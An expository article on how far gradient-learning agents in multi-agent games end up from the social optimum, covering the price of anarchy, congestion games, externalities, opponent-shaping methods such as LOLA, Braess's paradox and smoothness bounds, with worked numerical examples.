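# How far from the social optimum do gradient-learning agents end up?

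## Games, gradient learning and the social optimum

Multi-agent learning is the study of learning systems that share an environment, where each system's behaviour affects how well the others do. Many such systems learn by gradient descent. Each has a loss, a number that falls as its performance improves, and it repeatedly makes the small change to its own behaviour that lowers this loss fastest. A system learning alone in this way reduces the loss its designer chose, but when several learn at once, each adjusts its behaviour to reduce a different loss, and the sum of their losses can end up well above the lowest sum they could have reached together.

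Game theorists and computer scientists measure this waste with a ratio called the price of anarchy, and they have proved many upper limits on it. Most of those limits concern agents that have reached an equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Agents in the middle of training may be far from equilibrium, so it takes some work to determine how far the limits apply to them.

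### Losses, the optimum and equilibrium

A game has n agents. Agent i chooses a strategy xᵢ, and the list of everyone's choices, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), is the joint strategy. Agent i's loss fᵢ(x) depends on the whole list. This is the notation of Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, a paper on agents that adjust their own incentives while they learn. Adding up the losses gives the social cost:

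C(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x)

A social optimum is a joint strategy with the lowest possible social cost. Some authors use payoffs instead of losses and maximize the sum, which they call welfare, but this changes only the sign.

The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or confess. Each entry below gives the years in prison for suspect 1, then for suspect 2.

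| | Suspect 2 stays silent | Suspect 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1 stays silent** | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Suspect 1 confesses** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

The social optimum is for both to stay silent, at a social cost of 4. But confessing saves a suspect one year whatever the other does (1 instead of 2, or 4 instead of 5), so two self-interested suspects both confess, and the social cost is 8.

Mutual confession is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can lower its own loss by changing only its own strategy. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium as a joint strategy that "counters" itself. One joint strategy counters another if each agent's strategy in the first is the best available against the other agents' strategies in the second. This definition does not depend on the sum of the losses, so an equilibrium need not be a social optimum, and in this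 game its total loss is twice the optimum's.

### From a choice to a gradient step

Gradient descent needs something it can change by a small amount, and there is nothing halfway between silence and confession. The usual way round this is to let agents randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the available actions, and the loss becomes an expected loss. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that the two suspects confess. Averaging the table's entries gives

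f₁(x) = 2 − x₁ + 3x₂ and f₂(x) = 2 − x₂ + 3x₁

The joint strategy is now a point in the unit square. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) represents every two-agent, two-action game this way. Each agent's loss is a smooth function on the square, and each agent can compute the slope of its own loss with respect to its own strategy.

In simultaneous gradient descent all agents take a step at the same moment:

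xᵢ ← xᵢ − η ∇ᵢfᵢ(x)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate, and ∇ᵢfᵢ is the gradient of agent i's loss with respect to its own strategy, with the other agents' strategies held fixed. As η shrinks towards zero, the updates approach a smooth path that follows the differential equation dxᵢ/dt = −∇ᵢfᵢ(x). Theorists often prefer this continuous-time form because it is easier to analyse, but real learners take steps of finite size and can behave quite differently from it.

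In the prisoner's dilemma, the slope of f₁ in x₁ is −1 everywhere, so each step raises x₁ by η. The same holds for f₂ and x₂. If both suspects start with a 0.2 chance of confessing and η = 0.1, then after eight steps both confess with certainty and the social cost has risen from 4.8 to 8.

The ninth step would take both probabilities to 1.1, which is above the maximum of 1, so projection moves the point back to the nearest allowed one, where both are 1. (Singh and colleagues instead drop the part of the gradient that points out of the square, which has the same effect here.) With more than two actions, the allowed set is all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Suppose an agent plays three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their expected losses are 1, 2 and 4, and η is 0.1. The raw step gives 0.6, 0 and −0.3. The nearest probability distribution is 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so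 the agent drops its worst action and moves that probability to its best one.

Neural networks need no projection, because their strategies are lists of weights that can take any value. But their losses are not convex (roughly, not bowl-shaped). *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a Nash equilibrium may then not exist, and that gradient methods could not reliably find one even if it did. The realistic target is a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by a small change to its own strategy, though a large change might still help.

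### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

The price of anarchy of a game is the social cost of its worst Nash equilibrium divided by the social cost of the social optimum. For the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 8/4 = 2. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal. The strict definition assumes positive losses, because the ratio does not measure inefficiency when total losses can be zero or negative.

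The ratio comes from *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999), a study of how much performance the Internet loses because its users act without a central authority. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou first called it the coordination ratio, then the price of anarchy in the journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (2009). Their simplest case has two agents, each with one unit of traffic, and two identical links. An agent's delay is the total traffic on the link it uses. If each agent picks a link by tossing a fair coin, the other agent expects the same delay on either link and can't gain by changing its strategy. The coin tosses are therefore an equilibrium, in which the agents choose the same link half the time.

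Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou defined the social cost as the expected load on the busiest link. When the two agents choose links by coin toss, this cost is 3/2, against an optimum of 1. They proved that with two identical links the ratio never exceeds 3/2, however many agents there are. C(x) instead adds up the agents' delays, which total 4 if they collide and 2 otherwise. The average is 3, against an optimum of 2, so the ratio is again 3/2. The two measures agree here by coincidence, and bounds for one do not generally carry over to the other.

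The two-link game also has good equilibria. If each agent uses a different link, neither wants to switch, and the total delay is the optimal 2. The price of stability compares the *best* equilibrium with the optimum, and here it is 1. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues argue for this measure when a protocol can propose a solution that users then accept or reject, because a sensible designer would propose the best stable one.

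The price of anarchy and the price of stability can be far apart. Suppose k users need to travel between the same two places and can choose between two connections, which cost 1 and k. The users of a connection split its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive connection, each pays 1. Switching alone to the cheap one would also cost 1, so this is an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is therefore k, while the price of stability is 1 because sharing the cheap connection is also an equilibrium. Nobody proposes an equilibrium to agents that follow their own gradients, so a low price of stability shows only that a good equilibrium was available to them. A bound on the price of anarchy covers any equilibrium they reach.

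### Potential games and congestion games

A potential game has a single function Φ(x) that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own loss whenever that agent alone changes its strategy. If the losses are differentiable, simultaneous gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent on Φ. Most games have no such function. Letcher and colleagues give a test based on second derivatives, which requires the effect of agent j's strategy on agent i's gradient to equal the effect of i's strategy on j's. The prisoner's dilemma passes this test, with Φ = −x₁ − x₂. But its social cost is 4 + 2x₁ + 2x₂, which equals 4 − 2Φ, so every step that lowers the potential raises the social cost. A potential makes it much easier to show that learning converges, but does not by itself guarantee that it converges near the social optimum.

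Congestion games are the best-studied potential games. Each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route. The loss from using a resource depends only on how many agents use it, and an agent's total loss is the sum over its resources. The potential, which Anshelevich and colleagues credit to Rosenthal, is the sum of the losses that users would incur on arrival if they joined each resource one at a time. In the two-link game, the potential is 1 + 2 = 3 when the agents share a link and 1 + 1 = 2 when they use separate links. An agent that moves from a shared link to an empty one lowers both its own delay and the potential by 1.

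Anshelevich and colleagues used this function to bound the price of stability when k users share the costs of a network equally. For any choice of routes, the potential is at least the total cost and at most H(k) times the total cost, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If users start at the optimum and take turns switching to cheaper routes, the potential can only fall, so the equilibrium where they stop costs at most H(k) times the optimum. For ten users that factor is about 2.9, while the worst equilibrium can cost ten times the optimum. The argument depends on starting at the optimum, which learners usually don't do.

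A congestion game is atomic if its agents are countable and each one noticeably affects the load. Atomic games can have several equilibria with different costs. In *Routing Games*, Roughgarden (2007) gives an example with four drivers on a triangle of roads, where each driver can go directly or take a two-road detour. If all go directly, they are in equilibrium and the total cost is 4, which is the optimum. If all take the detour, two drivers have a cost of 3 and two have a cost of 2. This is also an equilibrium, since no driver gains by switching alone, and its total cost of 10 makes the price of anarchy 2.5.

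In a non-atomic game each agent is negligibly small, like one car in a city's traffic, and a joint strategy is described by the fraction of traffic on each route. In Pigou's classic example, one road always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. The second road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the average trip lasts an hour. The average is lowest when traffic splits evenly. Half the cars then take an hour and half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. All equilibria of a non-atomic routing game have the same average travel time, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability.

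### The argument for bounded inefficiency

Put together, these definitions suggest a short argument that gradient learners cannot do too badly:

1. The learners reach an equilibrium, or at least have low regret, meaning that in hindsight no single fixed strategy would have served any of them much better.
2. Every such outcome costs at most ρ times the social optimum.
3. So the learners' social cost is at most ρ times the optimum.

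The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on whether the two premises hold for the same learners in the same game. On the first premise, Roughgarden (2015) argues in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that a price-of-anarchy bound is meaningful only if the agents reach an equilibrium. They may fail to coordinate on one of several equilibria, finding one may be computationally intractable, or the game may have none without randomisation. Roughgarden's remedy is to prove the second premise, the bound itself, for wider classes of outcomes. The widest is the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over joint strategies in which no agent gains by committing beforehand to one fixed strategy. The time-averaged play of low-regret learners approaches this set.

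The first premise is also less natural for gradient learners than Nash's definition suggests. In that definition, an agent picks the best reply from everything available to it. Singh and colleagues studied gradient learners because they expected this calculation to become intractable once strategies are complicated parametric objects. *Inverse-Weighted Survival Games*, a 2021 machine-learning paper, describes a simultaneous gradient step as each player making its best possible move at each instant, but that is true only if the moves are very small.

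In the two-link game, small gradient steps can lead to a lower total delay than full best responses. Let p and q be the probabilities that the two agents use the first link. The first agent's expected delay is 2 − p − q + 2pq, so its slope in p is 2q − 1. Suppose p and q both start at 0.51. Each agent expects the first link to be slightly busier, so an agent that makes a full best response stops using it. Both agents therefore move to the second link, then both move back, and they keep switching together forever at a total delay of 4. Gradient learners with η = 0.1 instead each lower their probability by 0.002 on the first step. Their probabilities approach 0.5, where the expected total is 3. If they start slightly apart, say at 0.52 and 0.50, small gradient steps separate them until each has its own link, at the optimal total of 2.

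So gradient learners reach the equilibrium that sets the price of anarchy in this game only from exactly equal starting points. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, argue that in congestion games, the worst equilibria behind the tight bounds are often unstable points that learning almost never converges to. They also find that the equilibrium bound can be too low. In some non-atomic games, learners that take large steps never settle, and their average cost is far above what the bound allows.

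## How gradient descent can raise everyone's loss

When several agents learn at once, each agent's gradient step also changes the other agents' losses, but the agent's own gradient doesn't measure that effect.

### What one agent's step does to the rest

In the continuous-time version of simultaneous gradient descent, each strategy moves at the rate dxᵢ/dt = −∇ᵢfᵢ. A change in xᵢ affects the social cost C through agent i's own loss, with slope ∇ᵢfᵢ, and through everyone else's losses, with slope eᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∇ᵢfⱼ. The chain rule then gives

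dC/dt = −Σᵢ ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖² − Σᵢ ⟨∇ᵢfᵢ, eᵢ⟩

The vector eᵢ is agent i's externality. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) defines the externality as the marginal social cost minus the agent's own marginal cost, which equals eᵢ when the social cost is the sum of the losses.

The sum of squared gradients measures the progress that agents make on their own losses, and it can only lower the social cost C. The externality sum can have either sign. If a step that helps agent i also helps the others, the inner product of ∇ᵢfᵢ and eᵢ is positive and C falls faster. If the step hurts them, the inner product is negative, and subtracting it raises C. The social cost rises overall when the net harm to others exceeds the agents' progress on their own losses.

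In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, f₁ = 2 − x₁ + 3x₂, so each suspect's own gradient is −1 and each externality is 3. Each suspect's own move lowers their loss at a rate of 1, while the other's move raises it at a rate of 3. Own progress therefore contributes −2 to dC/dt and the externalities contribute +6, so the social cost climbs at a rate of 4. An agent's own gradient does not limit how much harm its step does. If the 3 in both losses were 300, the learners would follow the same path, since their own gradients would not change, but the social cost would climb at a rate of 598.

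The balance also tends to get worse as learning settles. If the agents approach an equilibrium away from the edges of their strategy sets, their own gradients shrink towards zero, and the squares of those gradients shrink faster. The externality sum contains each own gradient only once, so it usually dominates by the end. At the equilibrium, the own gradients are zero and the slope of C in xᵢ is just eᵢ. Unless eᵢ is also zero, a small change in xᵢ would lower C, but no agent's gradient points towards it.

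### A game where learning ends at the worst outcome

Gemp and colleagues built a two-agent game to show how bad this can get. Each agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the losses are

f₁ = x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ) and f₂ = x₂² + 1/(x₁² + κ)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. One can think of xᵢ as effort. An agent pays for its own effort through the square, and the other agent benefits from it through the fraction.

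Agent 1's gradient is 2x₁ whatever agent 2 does, so each gradient step multiplies x₁ by 1 − 2η. Both strategies shrink towards 0, and (0, 0) is the only Nash equilibrium, with a loss of 1/κ for each agent. The social optimum minimises the total loss, where the terms containing x₁ are x₁² + 1/(x₁² + κ). Their sum is lowest when x₁² = 1 − κ, and by symmetry the same holds for x₂, so each agent's loss at the social optimum is 2 − κ.

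Take κ = 0.1, so that the optimal loss is 1.9 per agent, and start both agents at 0.9, close to the optimal 0.949. With η = 0.1 the run goes like this:

| Steps taken | x₁ = x₂ | Cost of own effort | Cost from the other's low effort | Loss of each agent | Ratio to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.52 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.33 | 2.32 | 2.65 | 1.39 |
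| 5 | 0.295 | 0.09 | 5.35 | 5.44 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.01 | 9.15 | 9.16 | 4.82 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.00 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 5.26 |

On the first step, each agent lowers its own loss from effort by 0.29 and raises the other's loss by 0.52. Substituting into the formula for dC/dt shows that the harm an agent does is 1/(xᵢ² + κ)² times its own progress, a factor that rises from 1.2 at the start to close to 100 near the equilibrium. The last column tracks inefficiency during learning instead of only at the end. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) introduces a measure of this kind for congestion games, called the "price of learning".

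Even if both agents begin at 1, near the optimum, their losses fall slightly at first, reach the optimal 1.9 as the strategies pass 0.949, and then climb to 10 like the others. The learners converge to (0, 0), which has the highest total loss of any joint strategy in the game for any κ below about 0.618.

Gemp and colleagues give the price of anarchy of this game as 1/κ, which would be 10 here. But 1/κ is only the equilibrium loss of one agent, and their own definition compares totals:

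(2/κ) / (2(2 − κ)) = 1/(κ(2 − κ))

For κ = 0.1 that is 20/3.8, or about 5.3. The correction doesn't affect the main point, because both expressions grow without limit as κ approaches 0.

### Why anticipating the other learner does not help here

An obvious suggestion is to make the agents less naive. Plain gradient descent treats the other agents as fixed, when in fact they are learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA for short, that drops this assumption. A LOLA agent predicts the other agent's next gradient step and minimises the loss it will have after that step:

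f₁(x₁, x₂ − α∇₂f₂(x₁, x₂))

Here α is the step size it expects the other agent to use. The expected step depends on x₁, so agent 1 can choose x₁ partly to steer it. This is called opponent shaping. For small α and one-dimensional strategies, the gradient that agent 1 follows is approximately

∂f₁/∂x₁ − α (∂²f₁/∂x₁∂x₂)(∂f₂/∂x₂) − α (∂²f₂/∂x₁∂x₂)(∂f₁/∂x₂)

The term containing f₂'s second derivative is the shaping term. It measures how a change in x₁ would alter agent 2's gradient and whether agent 1 would gain as a result. The term containing f₁'s second derivative only adjusts for agent 2's anticipated next position. Foerster and colleagues left that adjustment out of their original rule. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restores it and also studies LookAhead, an older method that uses the adjustment without the shaping term. The paper's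 own method, stable opponent shaping (SOS), strengthens or weakens the shaping term during training.

Each of these corrections is multiplied by a mixed second derivative, and those are all zero in the effort game because each loss is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Agent 2's gradient is 2x₂ for every value of x₁, so agent 1 can predict agent 2's next step perfectly but cannot influence it. LOLA, LookAhead and SOS therefore all reduce to plain gradient descent and go to (0, 0). Gemp and colleagues conclude that "the fault lies in the game, not the learning". They add that predicting more steps ahead would change nothing either, since an agent that knows the other's whole path to 0 still does best by playing 0.

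The losses in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma are also sums of separate functions of x₁ and x₂, so opponent shaping leaves both suspects confessing.

### Where anticipation can help

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the mixed derivatives are no longer zero because the agents can react to the previous round. Foerster and colleagues had each agent learn five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. How readily agent 1 punishes defection then affects how much agent 2 gains by defecting, and so affects agent 2's gradient.

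The reward per round was −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of plain gradient learners averaged −1.98, which is almost constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81% of their play matched tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other agent's last move), compared with 21% for the plain learners. When a LOLA agent was paired with a plain learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the plain learner got −1.54, so both did better than a pair of plain learners. Letcher and colleagues found that SOS matched LOLA in this game, while LookAhead agents mostly defected. This suggests that the cooperation comes from shaping and not from prediction alone.

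The effect also appeared with neural networks, though less clearly. In the Coin Game, two agents on a grid earn a point for any coin they pick up, but the other agent loses two points if the coin is its colour. Plain learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, and this fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour.

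Non-zero mixed derivatives give an agent some influence over the others, but using it can raise losses. Letcher and colleagues show this with a tandem whose riders face opposite ways, with losses (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. The total loss depends only on s = x + y and equals 2s² − 2s, which has its minimum of −1/2 at s = 1/2. Plain gradient descent settles at s = 1, with a total of 0. With a step size of 0.1, two LOLA agents settle at s = 4/3, with a total of 8/9. Each pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, but neither does. LOLA assumes that the other agent is a plain gradient learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. According to *COLA* (2022), earlier work had only hypothesised that this inconsistency causes the behaviour. SOS returns the tandem to the equilibrium, where the total is 0, still above the optimum of −1/2.

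Later methods need a similar way to influence the other agent. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes one such method, LOQA. It models the other agent as favouring actions with higher estimated value, and it influences that agent by shaping those estimates. In the effort game, agent 1 can raise or lower the value of all of agent 2's actions together, but it cannot change which one is best.

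### A road network and a larger prisoner's dilemma

The effort game is artificial, but the same mechanism operates in Braess's paradox, a well-known traffic problem in which opening a new road makes everyone's journey longer. In the version that Gemp and colleagues tested, four drivers travel from S to E, through either A or B. These travel times reproduce their results: the roads from S to A and from B to E each take 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on them, and the roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. Two drivers take each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

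Now someone opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all. The shortcut route S–A–B–E is quicker for any driver, whatever the others do. Suppose the drivers switch to it one at a time:

| Drivers on the shortcut | Minutes saved by the latest to switch | Minutes added to the others' trips | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 260 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 265 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 290 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | 295 |
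| 4 | 5 | 30 | 320 |

Each driver saves time by switching, but each switch adds more time in total to the other drivers' trips than it saves. Once all four have switched, every trip takes 80 minutes, and a driver who switched back alone would take 85.

Gemp and colleagues had the drivers learn probabilities for the three routes by gradient descent with exact gradients, in 1,000 runs from random starting strategies. Without the shortcut, the drivers approached the optimum. With the shortcut, they converged to the 80-minute equilibrium, which gives a price of anarchy of 80/65, or about 1.23. This ratio is much lower than in the effort game because each driver can do only limited harm, adding ten minutes to each trip on a road and delaying at most three others. The experiment was a test case for a method that changes the drivers' incentives as they learn, which a later section covers.

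Their other example is a prisoner's dilemma with smooth, bowl-shaped losses. Two agents choose numbers x₁ and x₂, and their losses are f₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − c)² and f₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − c)², where c is a positive constant and choosing 0 means defection. Each agent wants its own number to be 0 and the other's to be c. Gradient descent takes both numbers to 0, where each loss is c², but each loss would be c²/2 if both agents chose c/2.

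With n agents, each agent i picks a separate number xᵢⱼ for every other agent j. Agent j wants that number to be c, while agent i and the bystanders want it to be 0. Each number adds (n − 1)xᵢⱼ² + (xᵢⱼ − c)² to the social cost, which is the sum of all agents' losses. The social cost is lowest when every xᵢⱼ = c/n, where it equals (n − 1)²c². The gradient of agent i's own loss with respect to xᵢⱼ is 2xᵢⱼ, so gradient descent again takes every number to 0. Agents that start out more cooperative than c/n lower the social cost until they reach c/n and raise it after that.

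Gemp and colleagues give the price of anarchy as n/(c(n − 1)) and conclude that it grows without bound as c approaches 0. This seems to be a slip. They use an equilibrium total of n(n − 1)c, but setting every number to 0 in their loss function gives n(n − 1)c². The c² then cancels, so the ratio is n/(n − 1) for every c. The two formulas agree at c = 1, the value in their main experiment, where ten agents give a ratio of 10/9. Rescaling also shows that the ratio can't depend on c, since measuring every strategy in units of c multiplies all the losses by c². The gap in this game is therefore at most a factor of 2, with two agents, and it shrinks as more agents join because each new bystander agrees with the defector.

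### Games without a gap

Nash equilibria rarely meet even Pareto efficiency, a weaker standard than the social optimum. A joint strategy is Pareto-efficient if no other joint strategy would make some agent better off without making another worse off. Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, proved that in almost all games with smooth payoffs, a Nash equilibrium can be Pareto-efficient only if at least one agent is at a corner of its strategy set, such as an action played with certainty. Away from the corners, an efficient equilibrium requires a coincidence between the agents' gradients that nearly any small change to the payoffs would destroy.

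One of Dubey's examples also shows that a Pareto-efficient outcome can have a total loss well above the minimum. Two agents choose a point in the unit square, with agent 1 setting the horizontal coordinate and agent 2 the vertical. Each agent's loss is the squared distance from that point to its own favourite point. Suppose the favourites are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4). Each agent moves its coordinate to its favourite value, so they end at (0.2, 0.4) with a total loss of 0.32. The midpoint between the favourites, (0.4, 0.6), would be better for both, with a total loss of 0.16. If agent 2's favourite is instead (0.2, 0.4), the equilibrium stays the same but is now Pareto-efficient, because it is agent 2's favourite point. Its total loss is 0.16, twice the 0.08 at the new midpoint, (0.2, 0.6).

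*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2018) identifies a class of games in which every Nash equilibrium is Pareto-efficient despite externalities. In these games, each agent is affected by how well off the others are, but not directly by what they do. The result does not imply that these equilibria minimize total loss.

Corners can also keep agents at the social optimum when their losses change slightly. Suppose that confessing in the prisoner's dilemma added half a year to the other suspect's sentence instead of three years. Then f₁ = 2 − x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the social cost is 4 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. Both suspects still confess, and each confession still harms the other suspect, but by less than the one who confesses gains. Both confessing is therefore the social optimum, and would remain so if the sentences were slightly different.

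Payments can also close the gap between the Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the two coincide if each agent pays a charge per unit of its strategy equal to its externality at equilibrium, provided that the equilibrium is unique and the social cost is strictly convex. The social cost in the effort game is not strictly convex, but a fixed subsidy per unit of effort still works. With κ = 0.1, a subsidy of about 1.90 changes the part of the loss an agent controls to xᵢ² − 1.90xᵢ, which is lowest at the optimal effort, 0.949.

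In the simplest case, all agents share the same loss. Then eᵢ = (n − 1)∇ᵢfᵢ and both sums in the formula for dC/dt have the same sign, so the social cost never rises under gradient flow. If the shared loss has a single minimum and no other flat points, the agents reach the optimum and the price of anarchy is 1.

Both conditions on the shared loss matter. Letcher and colleagues give the example f₁ = f₂ = xy, where one agent chooses any number x and the other any number y. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can change the product while the other plays 0, but the agents could lower their loss indefinitely by moving in opposite directions. Gradient learners escape this equilibrium unless they start exactly on the line x = y. Separate minima are harder to escape. Gemp and colleagues describe a shared loss with minima at −1 and −0.75, and gradient descent ends at the worse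 one from more than a third of random starting points.

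## How price-of-anarchy bounds are proved, and what the ratio depends on

The games in the previous section had prices of anarchy ranging from 10/9 to unbounded. To bound the ratio for a whole class of games, a proof must show that agents cannot harm each other too much relative to the total cost. Many known proofs show this with the same step, which Roughgarden turned into a general condition called smoothness.

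### The smoothness inequality

Take two joint strategies, x and x*. Starting from x, let agent i alone switch to its strategy in x*, and record its loss fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's strategies in x. Then undo the switch and repeat with the next agent. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every x and x*, the recorded losses satisfy

Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(x*) + μ C(x)

Smoothness here is an inequality between costs and has nothing to do with differentiable losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, let x be mutual confession and x* mutual silence. The left side of the inequality adds up the sentence each suspect would get by staying silent while the other confesses. That sentence is 5 years, so the left side is 5 + 5 = 10. No single outcome has that total, because each 5 comes from a different outcome.

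Now let x be a Nash equilibrium and x* a social optimum, with λ positive and μ below 1. The bound takes three lines:

1. C(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x), by the definition of social cost.
2. Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ≤ Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ), because no agent gains by switching alone.
3. Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(x*) + μ C(x), by smoothness.

So (1 − μ) C(x) ≤ λ C(x*), and the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

Only the second line uses the fact that x is an equilibrium, and it requires only that no agent gain by switching to its own part of the optimum. Smoothness must hold at every x, whether or not x is an equilibrium, which is why Roughgarden could extend the same bound to learners that merely have low regret.

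The bound also weakens gradually if the agents are only close to equilibrium. Suppose each agent's current loss is at most 1 + ε times what it would be after any switch. The second line then gains a factor of 1 + ε, and the final bound becomes (1 + ε)λ / (1 − μ(1 + ε)), as long as the denominator is positive.

The prisoner's dilemma is (5/2, 0)-smooth, so its price of anarchy is at most 2.5. The true value is 2. The gap comes from the second line of the proof. The suspects' losses total 8 at the equilibrium, but that line uses the loss each would have after switching to silence alone, which is one year more, so its total is 10. A smoothness bound is exact only if every agent at the equilibrium is indifferent between its current strategy and its part of the optimum.

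Some games have no useful λ and μ. In one of Roughgarden's examples, agents build a network by choosing whom to link to, and every agent's loss is infinite if the network is disconnected. A good equilibrium may use quite different links from the optimum, so an agent that switches alone from its equilibrium links to its optimal ones can disconnect the network. The left side of the inequality is then infinite, and no finite λ and μ can satisfy it. Researchers have still bounded the price of anarchy in such games, but they had to consider switches chosen to suit the particular equilibrium.

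### Congestion games with countable agents

In an affine congestion game, a resource with k users delays each of them by ak + b, where a and b are never negative and can differ between resources. These games are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth.

To see why, let z be the number of agents using some resource in x, and y the number using it in x*. When an agent switches alone to its part of x*, it finds at most z + 1 users on that resource, including itself. Exactly y agents make a switch that involves the resource. It therefore adds at most y(a(z + 1) + b) to the left side of the smoothness inequality. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, whom Roughgarden credits with the key step, noticed that all non-negative integers satisfy

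y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

Multiplying the inequality by 3 and moving everything to the right leaves 5y² − 3yz + z² − 3y, which must be nonnegative. If y = 0, this is z², which is never negative. If y = 1, it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is zero at 1 and 2 and positive at every other integer. If y is 2 or more, it is a quadratic in z with no real roots, so it is always positive. The inequality can fail when y and z are not both whole numbers. For example, at y = 1 and z = 1.5, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is about 2.42.

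Multiplying by a takes care of the part of the delay that grows with load. The constant part requires by ≤ (5/3)by + (1/3)bz, which is true because b is not negative. Adding up over all resources gives

Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ) ≤ (5/3) C(x*) + (1/3) C(x)

and the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. If the agents are within 10% of equilibrium in the sense above, the bound rises to about 2.9.

The game in the first section, with four drivers on a triangle of roads, has a ratio of exactly 5/2. A second game, with three agents and six resources, also reaches this ratio and shows where each step of the proof becomes an equality. In this game, a resource with k users costs each of them k.

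| | Wasteful choice | Efficient choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | h₂, h₃, g₂ | h₁, g₁ |
| **Agent 2** | h₁, h₃, g₃ | h₂, g₂ |
| **Agent 3** | h₁, h₂, g₁ | h₃, g₃ |

If all three choose efficiently, no one shares anything and each agent pays 2, for a total of 6. If all three choose wastefully, every h has two users and every g has one, so each agent pays 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, for a total of 15. An agent that switched alone to its efficient choice would be the third user of its h and the second user of its g, and would still pay 3 + 2 = 5. So the wasteful outcome is an equilibrium, and the ratio is 15/6 = 5/2. These loads, with y = 1 everywhere and z equal to 1 or 2, also make the integer inequality an equality. Because the agents are exactly indifferent between their two choices, this equilibrium is unstable for most learners, but the bound still has to hold for it.

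Roughgarden proved that smoothness arguments always give the exact worst-case ratio for congestion games, whatever set of delay functions is allowed. But they can overestimate the ratio if the network is also restricted. For example, if each agent picks one of several parallel links with affine delays, and agents don't randomise, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. No smoothness argument can prove this bound, because it would then also apply to randomised equilibria, and in the two-link game from the first section, the equilibrium in which both agents toss coins has an expected total delay of 3/2 times the optimum.

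### Traffic made of negligible agents

The bound is lower when each agent is a negligible part of the traffic. Let z and y now be the amounts of traffic on a road in equilibrium and at the optimum, and let c(z) be the road's delay. In equilibrium every car already has a fastest route. If the cars took their optimal routes while every road kept its equilibrium delay, their total time therefore could not fall:

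Σ z c(z) ≤ Σ y c(z)

where the sums run over roads. With c(z) = az + b, each term on the right equals y c(y) + ay(z − y). The product y(z − y) is never more than z²/4, so

y c(z) ≤ y c(y) + (1/4) z c(z)

This is smoothness with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, and the bound is 1/(3/4) = 4/3. The argument has no z + 1 because one more car makes no noticeable difference. The last step again uses b ≥ 0.

Pigou's two roads from the first section reach this bound, and the gap widens if the variable road's delay rises more steeply with traffic. Suppose its delay is xᵖ hours instead of x, where x is the fraction of cars that take it. It is never slower than the one-hour road, so in equilibrium everyone still takes it and spends an hour. The average time over all cars is xᵖ⁺¹ + (1 − x), which is lowest when (p + 1)xᵖ = 1.

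| p | Share of cars on the variable road at the optimum | Average time at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 37 minutes | 1.63 |
| 4 | 67% | 28 minutes | 2.15 |
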